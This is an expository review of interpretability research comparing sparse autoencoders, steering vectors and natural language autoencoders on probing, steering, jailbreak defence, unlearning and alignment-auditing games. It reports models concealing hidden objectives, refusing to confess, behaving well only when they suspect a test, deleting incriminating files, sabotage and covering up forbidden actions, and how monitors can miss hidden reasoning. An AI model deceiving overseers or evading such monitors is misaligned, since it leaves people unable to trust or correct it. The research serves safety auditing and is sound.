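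Researchers can change a model's behaviour with a steering vector. They average the model's activations on texts with a concept, subtract the average on texts without it, and add a multiple of the result to the activations as the model generates text. A negative multiple suppresses the concept. They can also ask for the behaviour in a prompt, or fine-tune the model by training its weights further. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, trains only a small addition to the weights.

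Training a dictionary takes far more compute than training a linear classifier. A dictionary of a million latents for Gemma-2-9B, trained on 16 billion tokens, takes about 7 × 10²⁰ operations by the formula in the first section. Running the model on 1,024 examples of 1,024 tokens each, enough to train a good linear classifier, takes about 2 × 10¹⁶. The dictionary can serve many tasks, but even if a hundred tasks share it, it takes several hundred times as much compute per task as the classifier.

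### Detecting known concepts

A dictionary might still be worthwhile when labelled data are scarce. A linear classifier with 3,584 weights can separate 20 examples into two classes in many ways, most of which rely on coincidences in those examples. If the dictionary already has a latent for the concept, a researcher only has to find it and set a threshold.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from recognising the phrase "living room" to judging whether a headline had run on the front page. For each task, they trained a sparse-probing classifier on 16 or 128 latents and compared it with five methods that use the raw activation, including ordinary linear classifiers and small neural networks.

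They measured what a researcher would gain by adding the dictionary to this toolkit. For each task, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data, and the score is that method's AUC on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, the researcher would pick the dictionary on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it lowered the average score slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, and flipping up to half of the training labels. On average, the dictionary gave no meaningful improvement at any setting, and a dictionary for Llama-3.1 8B did no better. The dictionary also lost when they compared it directly with the best alternative. This comparison matters because a larger toolkit gives the researcher more chances to pick a method that did well on the validation data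 by luck, which could hide a benefit from the dictionary.

It also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent in a dictionary of 131,000 seemed to represent living rooms and identified the English phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Linear classifiers can still work when the language changes. Wiryadi (2026) tested classifiers that detect high-stakes conversations on translations into Indonesian, a language absent from their training data. The average AUC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B, and by a similar amount on Gemma 3 12B. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results show that a latent with a readable label isn't necessarily robust.

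In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported the same weakness on a task closer to a safety team's work, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear classifiers trained on the model's activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt they had not been trained on. No single autoencoder latent could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents fit the data well and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear classifier trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on new kinds of prompt, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

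Dictionary width made almost no difference in the 113-task study. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. Averaged over the other settings, the narrowest did best by a very small margin. The 256-fold increase in training compute did not improve performance on these tasks, but allowing more active latents per token did.

The study also shows that a weak competitor can easily make a dictionary look better than it is. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that dictionary classifiers that used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text slightly outperformed their competitors on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the dictionary's win rate against classifiers that used only the last token rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The win rate fell to 8.7% when they let the competing classifiers use every token too.

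One result did favour a wide dictionary. A latent in the million-latent dictionary fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset had labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models classified a quarter of the labels in a sample as wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a classifier using that one latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary linear classifier, probably because a single threshold has little capacity to fit the label errors. But the researchers later found that they could also have discovered the faulty labels with the ordinary classifier in the same way, by reading the sentences where its prediction differed from the label.

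### Steering a model

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for both detection and steering in AxBench, a benchmark built on Gemma-2-2B and 9B. In the steering test, the model must follow an ordinary instruction while including a given concept, for example by mentioning baseball when asked to write a poem. A language model rates the result 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a well-written poem that doesn't mention baseball scores zero.

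Prompting averaged 0.89, LoRA 0.62, steering vectors 0.24 and dictionary latents 0.17. On detection, the simple difference between two averages reached an AUC of 0.94, against 0.70 for the dictionary. The dictionaries had about 16,000 latents, and the benchmark's main comparison did not vary this number.

Part of the shortfall came from bad labels. AxBench took its concepts from Neuronpedia's automatically written labels, and a latent with the wrong label will steer the model towards the wrong concept. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to choose the latent, the detection score rose to 0.92.

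In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took this further. They labelled latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries by matching them to user tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They also tuned the steering strength for each latent, where AxBench had used one strength for all. With these changes, steering with latents came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA but still fell short of prompting.

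Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that dictionaries contain some directions that steer well. But they kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, after filtering for latents likely to steer well, so the result is less informative for a team that needs one particular concept. AxBench starts with the concept and then looks for a latent. Their method also needs labelled data, so it loses one of a dictionary's main advantages over a steering vector. They point out that prompting is a somewhat unfair competitor, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters for studying the model's internals, but not to someone who only wants to change its behaviour.

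Prompts are less dependable when users try to defeat them, and a dictionary has done better in that setting. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries to defend four models against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. They compared a harmful request with and without a jailbreak, looking at the latents active on the words the two prompts shared, and used a statistical test to find the latents that changed consistently. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted those latents back towards their values without the jailbreak.

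On all four models, this gave a better trade-off between safety and general ability than an ordinary steering vector, especially against kinds of attack that were not in the training data. It preserved knowledge, instruction-following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Latent adversarial training, a fine-tuning method, reached higher peak safety on three of the models, but its strength cannot be adjusted after training.

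The defence needs the dictionary only during preparation. Let Δ be the average shift in the latents, m a mask that keeps the selected ones, and α the strength of the intervention. Assogba and colleagues decode the shifted latents and add back the original reconstruction error, so the new activation is

D(z + α m⊙Δ) + b + (x − Dz − b) = x + α D(m⊙Δ)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The last term is the same for every token, so the finished defence is itself a steering vector. The dictionary's contribution is to remove parts of the raw difference that have nothing to do with the jailbreak. This is a real gain over a simple method on a safety task, but it often took tens or hundreds of latents, too many to amount to a short explanation of why jailbreaks work. Nor did it reward the usual measures of quality. Neither sparsity nor reconstruction error tracked how well a dictionary worked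 as a defence.

### Removing knowledge

Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to deleting dangerous knowledge, since a person could read the feature labels and see what the edit removes. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on questions about hazardous biology in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options.

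Setting a relevant latent to zero had no noticeable effect. In one example, a latent for evolution and natural selection fired on the correct answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model still gave that answer with a probability above 0.99 after the researchers set the latent to zero. It changed its answer only when they set the latent to about −18 or below, far outside its normal range. An edit that works only at such extreme values is weak evidence that the latent held the knowledge.

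Farrell and colleagues compared editing 10, 20 or 50 sparse autoencoder latents with RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's activations on dangerous text. Both removed similar amounts of dangerous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoder edits damaged the model's answers on subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but increased its loss on ordinary web text less. The researchers concluded that either the autoencoders or the editing methods would have to improve to match fine-tuning, and suggested trying autoencoders with more than the 16,000 latents they used.

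Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) have since varied the autoencoder's width in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They taught four small models facts about fictional authors, then tried to make each model forget one author at a time by weakening the 50 to 500 latents most specific to that author. They measured selectivity, which is the rise in loss on the facts to forget divided by the rise in loss on the facts to keep.

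| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Wider dictionaries helped a great deal in the two larger models and slightly hurt the smallest. In GPT-2 Large, wider dictionaries had less overlap between the latents active on the author to be forgotten and those active on other authors, which fits the idea that they separate that author from the others more cleanly.

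This is the best evidence in these comparisons that width helps with a practical task, but the score could also rise for other reasons. Weakening 500 latents affects 12% of the narrowest dictionary and less than 1% of the widest, so the edit becomes more precise as width grows. Hatua and colleagues also describe running the model on the decoder's output without adding back the reconstruction error. Poor reconstruction would then raise the loss on both sets of facts and push the ratio towards 1, which is about where GPT-2 Large's narrowest dictionary scored. Better reconstruction alone could therefore account for some of the improvement. The ratio also doesn't measure how much the model forgot, since rises of 0.06 and 0.01 score the same as rises of 0.6 and 0.1. The experiment included no fine-tuning method or steering vector, so we can't tell from it whether the extra width would have closed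 the gap that Farrell and colleagues found.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and awareness of being tested

Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025 has influenced this debate more than most of the benchmarks. Anthropic put the model in 100 invented situations that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80 it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use.

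Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers tried fourteen directions to suppress this awareness inside the model. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were steering vectors, each made by subtracting the activation on one short prompt from the activation on another. In one pair, one prompt described the AI as undergoing testing and the other described it as having a conversation with a user.

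Suppressing any of the fourteen directions made the model mention testing less often. Misbehaviour stayed at zero for some directions, rose to between 1% and 5% for many, and reached 8–9% at most. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the disturbance alone was not the cause. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the situations without steering.

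The 8–9% figure is rough because eight cases in a hundred are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, and picking the highest of fourteen results tends to overstate the effect. On a second set of 50 situations, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, and on a third, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained part of the model's good behaviour, but that the model had also genuinely improved.

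Google DeepMind's interpretability team also concluded that dictionaries had not beaten simple steering despite years of effort to find cleaner directions. That is a fair summary, but the experiment was not designed to compare the two methods. Its researchers chose steering strengths by trial and error and scaled the two kinds of direction differently. Both kinds worked. Suppressing the vector for testing led the model to delete incriminating files that it had previously refused to delete. In longer simulated audits, steering with either the "Fake or suspicious content" latent or a vector contrasting fictional with real scenarios increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The vectors, however, took only a few short prompts to make.

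The dictionary did provide evidence that the vectors could not. Four of the ten latents had drawn attention because they became more active on tests of misbehaviour as training went on, suggesting that the model increasingly represented those tests as artificial. The researchers would have suspected this anyway, because the model repeatedly wrote that the tests were artificial. Such evidence would be far more valuable for a model that detected the tests but didn't mention this in its output.

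*Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* describes similar work on an open model, using latents from Gemma Scope 2 to alter evaluation awareness in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

### DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it was moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, opened a talk about the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the Sonnet 4.5 case.

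The team's argument starts from reconstruction error. A perfect reconstruction made of readable parts would be very useful, but nobody expects one. No one has said what nonzero error is low enough, or what a person could do at 0.15 that they couldn't do at 0.20.

Improving a measure that has no target cannot show whether the method is working. The team spent much of 2024 designing dictionaries with a better trade-off between error and sparsity. It later judged that it had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether dictionaries could give a readable account of any activation.

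The team learned more from tasks, because a prediction about a task can turn out to be wrong. It had expected classifiers built from a few readable latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but the experiments on harmful intent mostly contradicted this. It therefore recommends choosing a task on which success would be real evidence of progress towards a safety goal, trying the simplest methods first, and developing new ones only where those fall short. On that basis, it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It judged them not useful enough to justify the amount of research going into them, though it did not call them useless.

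The premise about reconstruction error is hard to dispute. Giving sparse autoencoders lower priority because of poor task results also requires assuming that larger or better dictionaries would not soon do much better. The detection results support this assumption, since they stayed flat from 16,000 to a million latents. There is less evidence on steering and unlearning, and the results on jailbreaks and fictional authors count somewhat against the assumption.

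Tasks can mislead in the same way as reconstruction error. The team gives the example of a lie detector that could do very well on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss a model that deceives strategically. It proposes that researchers keep attacking their own tests and replace a task once it stops tracking the goal. Choosing tasks still takes judgement, but a failed task at least shows what the method could not do, which a reconstruction error of 0.2 does not.

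Critics of the change argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for, and that a field demanding results on a task within weeks may never find anything as important. The team conceded that this might be true and that its own members disagreed about it. But it argued that too many interpretability researchers already follow their curiosity, so the next one would do more good on a practical problem. It also suggested checking every couple of weeks whether an open-ended project had found anything testable. The evidence from dictionaries cannot settle this disagreement, because we would expect a few years of disappointing task results from either a dead end or a young science.

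### Discovering concepts nobody named

A different reply, in the 2025 position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accepts the negative results but denies that they matter much. The paper distinguishes tasks that start from a known concept from tasks that aim to find an unknown one. Someone building a classifier for harmful intent, or steering a model towards baseball, already has the concept in mind and can collect examples of it. A linear method that learns directly from those examples is then hard to beat. A researcher looking for an unexpected factor that biases a model's decisions has no examples to collect, but a dictionary can suggest candidates. DeepMind's team largely agrees and still considers dictionaries a powerful tool for this purpose.

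Kantamneni and colleagues tested a small version of this claim. In a dataset of human and AI writing, they found a sparse autoencoder latent that fires mostly on full stops and could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.82. This led them to discover that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then ran an ordinary linear classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. A simple method could therefore have revealed the flaw, although they thought of using it this way only after finding the problem with the sparse autoencoder. They also note that a linear classifier gives one direction per task, while a sparse autoencoder can separate several independent factors.

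Anthropic continued to use dictionaries in 2026. *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that sampled transcripts from the model's training. The system flagged transcripts in which latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) were unusually active. One flagged episode involved a latent for strategic manipulation. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, the researchers also used steering vectors and a tool that puts activations into words. A leading laboratory therefore found latents worth monitoring, but a linear classifier for deception might have flagged the same transcripts.

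Dictionary width could matter more for discovery than for any of the tasks above, because wider dictionaries cover rarer concepts, and an unexpected, dangerous concept might well be rare. To test whether a wider dictionary reveals more such concepts, researchers need a model with a secret that they know and the investigators don't, as in auditing games.

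## Finding hidden problems in a model as a test of understanding

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a flaw into a model, and a second group wins by describing it correctly. This is the closest available measure to what a safety team needs, because the investigators start without a list of concepts to look for and their answer can be clearly wrong. Like the debugging utility that Barez and colleagues propose, the game also measures how much any tool helps, as the success rate with the tool minus the success rate without it.

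### A hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to secretly aim for whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, and its scores can differ from what users want.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training worked. The model first learned from text that included invented documents about a fake academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The fake paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47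 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An investigator who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only a symptom of the underlying problem, which is that the model knows about errors in reward models and exploits them.

Three of the four human teams that played this game found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can play only once because they then know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start fresh any number of times. The agents could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

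The agent won 13% of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts would do about as well if someone could always recognise the right answer among them, since 1 − 0.87⁴ is 0.43. Giving the investigators more compute therefore raised the win rate substantially without any change to the dictionary. Both rates may be too high, because Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent.

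Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents could win with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained on text without those documents. They worry that the successful dictionary was just a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. They also worry that dictionaries may miss concepts that are rare in their own training text and concepts that a model has pieced together from many sources.

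A wider dictionary would not solve that problem, because a latent can learn a concept only from text that contains the concept. A laboratory could spend ten times the compute on a wider dictionary, train it on the same text, and fail this game in the same way.

### Fifty-six models with known flaws

A tool can do well in a single game because it happens to suit the flaw in that game. AuditBench has 56 target models, all made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the models using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used a milder or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. They report in their announcement that the models trained on documents confessed on about 51%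 of test prompts before this last step and about 2% after the stronger method.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It wrote 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them matched the true behaviour. It investigated every target 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows its success rate with ordinary chat plus one other tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
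|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the target model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. In text completion, the target continues plain text with no chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the investigator chooses the first words of the target's reply. These tools helped only when a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts for them. Without this help, the investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

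One target only praised Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, and no interpretability tool helped. When the investigator used user sampling with the helper, the target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed up on these messages and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the targets with the milder training against confession.

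For the dictionary test, Sheshadri and colleagues used an open dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B from the company Goodfire. They ran each target on 50 generic prompts and gave the investigator the most active latents, keeping only places in the text where those latents shared a theme. The dictionary helped little on any type of target.

The dictionary did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with the dictionary added, because latents for AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs when prefilling with the helper, and in 14 when using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

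Investigators can also fail to use good evidence. On the target that faked programming solutions, the dictionary had a directly relevant latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The gap limits what a better dictionary can achieve. Suppose a dictionary reveals useful evidence in 60% of models, and the investigator draws the right conclusion in a quarter of those. The investigator then finds the hidden problem in 15% of all the models. Widening the dictionary until it reveals evidence in 80% of models raises that to only 20%. A better investigator, who draws the right conclusion half the time, would reach 30% with the original dictionary.

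AuditBench used a single dictionary, so it can't show whether a wider one would have found more. Its investigator was also much weaker than the strongest model available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Results varied widely with the target's training. On the easiest type, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%, and the five tools that use the model's internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the hardest type, the average across tools was 22.2%, and those five tools made the investigator slightly worse. Nobody knows which type a naturally misaligned model would resemble. Narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, so flaws that arise naturally may be harder to find.

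Every AuditBench model has a flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a sound one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models among the five in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which made them easier to catch than the AuditBench models.

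### Putting activations into words

Someone using a dictionary has to work out what each latent means and then combine the active ones into an account of what the model is doing. In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, which writes that account directly.

It consists of two language models, both copied from the subject model. The verbaliser V takes an activation x and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor R sees only those paragraphs and produces a copy of the activation:

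x̂ = R(V(x))

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖², as it does for a sparse autoencoder, but the information passes through text instead of a list of latents. The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to better reconstructions.

At the start, the verbaliser cannot interpret an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. This alone let the pair explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised the figure to 60–80%, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding about the same amount.

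For Gemma-3-27B, going from 38% to 71% took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total was at most about 2 × 10²¹ operations. That upper limit is roughly three times the compute needed to train a million-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, so the two methods take broadly similar amounts of compute to train.

The verbaliser and the dictionary differ far more in how much compute they take to use. The verbaliser is as large as the subject model and writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one token takes roughly 500 times as much compute as running the subject model on it. For Gemma-2-9B, running the encoder of a million-latent dictionary takes less than half as much compute as running the model. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript with the verbaliser would produce about five million tokens of text, which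 is about the limit of what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider practical.

### Does better reconstruction mean better descriptions?

The training objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from the verbaliser's earlier writing style kept the descriptions in plain English.

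Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then checked whether the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. They trained natural language autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and used five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the text implied it. For all three models, scores on the tests rose as reconstruction improved.

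Some of the gains were small. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Opus had the worst reconstruction of the three models but the best results on four of the five tests, so reconstruction can't be used to rank descriptions of different models. The tests show that the descriptions gained information, but not that an investigator needed them to get it, because a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five.

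*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) looked for information that a model does not readily report. Qwen3-8B was asked to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a laboratory could have answered these questions by asking a stronger model, but it could not do so if the model under investigation were the strongest available.

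They also followed 12 training runs of 500 steps each, using four versions of the method. Every test score rose sharply during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became steadily better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to hide and a concept that the researchers had added to its activations. Scores for authors' ages stayed flat. Scores for a book's period and for the techniques Qwen used to solve mathematics problems fell, even though reconstruction was still improving.

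Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a description has limited space, and that training fills it with whatever most helps the reconstructor. A phrase that repeats part of the original text may improve the reconstruction more than a remark about the model's reasoning. A laboratory that tracked only reconstruction error would see steady progress throughout training, even during the last four-fifths, when some of the information it wanted was disappearing. Lower reconstruction error was therefore a reliable sign of more usable information early in training, but not later. These runs used one small model, so the measure may become unreliable at a different point for Claude.

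### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the version of Haiku 3.5 with the hidden motive. This time they trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text, without the invented Oxford documents. The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if its report established that the model knew its unusual behaviours were documented errors in reward models.

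Investigators could find the cause with only chat and the natural language autoencoder. In a typical success, the investigator asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read descriptions of the model's activations that called this a known bias of reward models. The natural language autoencoder also raised the success rate of investigators who could search all the training data. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in either case. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

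Searching the data could still be enough by itself. When investigators could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, they often typed "reward model" and found the answer almost at once. In that setting, the natural language autoencoder added nothing. Investigators with all the data did worse than those with only the pretraining text, because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. The autoencoder mainly helped investigators connect the biases to their cause, and did not significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

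The natural language autoencoder had an advantage over the sparse autoencoder in this comparison. Both of its parts began as copies of the altered model, so their weights already held knowledge of the fake paper, while a sparse autoencoder starts without it. This advantage would also be available in a real audit, since a laboratory can always copy the model it is auditing. But the verbaliser might mention reward models because its own weights hold information from the documents, rather than because the idea is present in the activation it is describing.

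The researchers also knew which layer to examine, because earlier work had found a latent for bias in reward models just before the model's midpoint. Natural language autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model named some of the biases but never the idea behind them. In a real audit, auditors wouldn't know the right layer in advance. The grading may have helped too, because the researchers had extended an older marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals.

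A case from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6 avoids these problems because nobody had planted the flaw. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For one prompt that mentioned vodka, the descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker even before that word appeared. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

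### Invented detail

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general statements about the theme of a text were more often right than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

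Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a weakness of the objective itself. Reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to pick out an activation, and a text can do that while describing the activation incorrectly, just as the nickname "Tiny" can identify a very tall man.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes the argument precise. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before making its copy. Every reconstruction would be as good as before, but a person reading the descriptions would reach the opposite conclusion. So even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that the descriptions mean what they seem to mean.

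Denamganaï then tested the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic's team had released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using 96 and 93 real conversations. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true summary and several false ones that differed in only one or two details. A judge had to rank the true summary first, using either the description of an activation or the conversation itself. The score corrects for what a judge could achieve with descriptions of the wrong conversations:

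gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

If a judge scores 0.40 with shuffled descriptions and 0.52 with the right ones, the gain is 0.12/0.60, or 20%.

For Qwen, judges could usually tell which conversation a description came from, with gains of 58–74%. They were much worse at telling the true summary from close fakes. On this task, a language model reading the descriptions gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. On Qwen's descriptions, a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser did just as well as the one that had, so a private code between the verbaliser and its reconstructor did not explain the failure. This suggests that the missing details were not in the text.

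An auditor can read the conversation anyway, so the more important test concerns something the auditor can't determine from it. Denamganaï placed hints in multiple-choice questions, then reran the model without each hint to check whether it had caused the model's answer. A linear classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing had found that scores on a similar test stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and suggested that activations might contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's classifier is evidence against that explanation, at least for these two models. Their activations did contain the information, but training did too little to make the verbaliser report it.

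Some of the false claims seem avoidable. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, and the descriptions lost little except some ability to report added concepts. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The method can also check only claims about the text, whereas an auditor most wants to trust claims about the model's reasoning, which are the hardest to verify.

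### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing aim of breaking models into parts and explaining how those parts produce behaviour. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

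One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to get. But much of Lindsey's case is that the work is urgent. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their output may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents need to know what the model was representing when it acted.

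The decision is therefore weak evidence about how much understanding more dictionary compute would yield. A team that expected larger dictionaries to keep yielding insight might still have set them aside in favor of work it needed within months.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Published tests of natural language autoencoders give some idea of what such a monitor can catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 from 16 evaluations, sampled 50 tokens from each, and looked for descriptions in which the model recognised that it was being tested. In ten of the evaluations, they found such descriptions in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model had never written that it suspected a test. Steering the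 model towards or away from that suspicion moved the measurement in the expected direction.

On one evaluation, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, the method found less suspicion of being tested than the model had openly expressed in its responses. Those responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the short passage in which the model mentioned a test.

To cover more of a transcript with less compute, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of tokens and described the average. Averaging made it easier to detect that Qwen internally represented a result as invented, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage. It also made a hidden word harder to recover, because the word appeared mostly in descriptions of activations from the very start of the model's reply, and averaging these with other activations diluted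 the signal.

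## Deriving a curve from compute to insight

No study has followed the same dictionaries from training compute all the way to a safety decision. A laboratory that wants to justify spending more therefore has to chain together results from different models and different tests. The argument has four premises:

1. More compute lowers a dictionary's reconstruction error.
2. A dictionary with lower error captures more of the subject model's concepts.
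3. Capturing more concepts gives researchers more correct explanations of the model.
4. More correct explanations lead to better decisions about safety.

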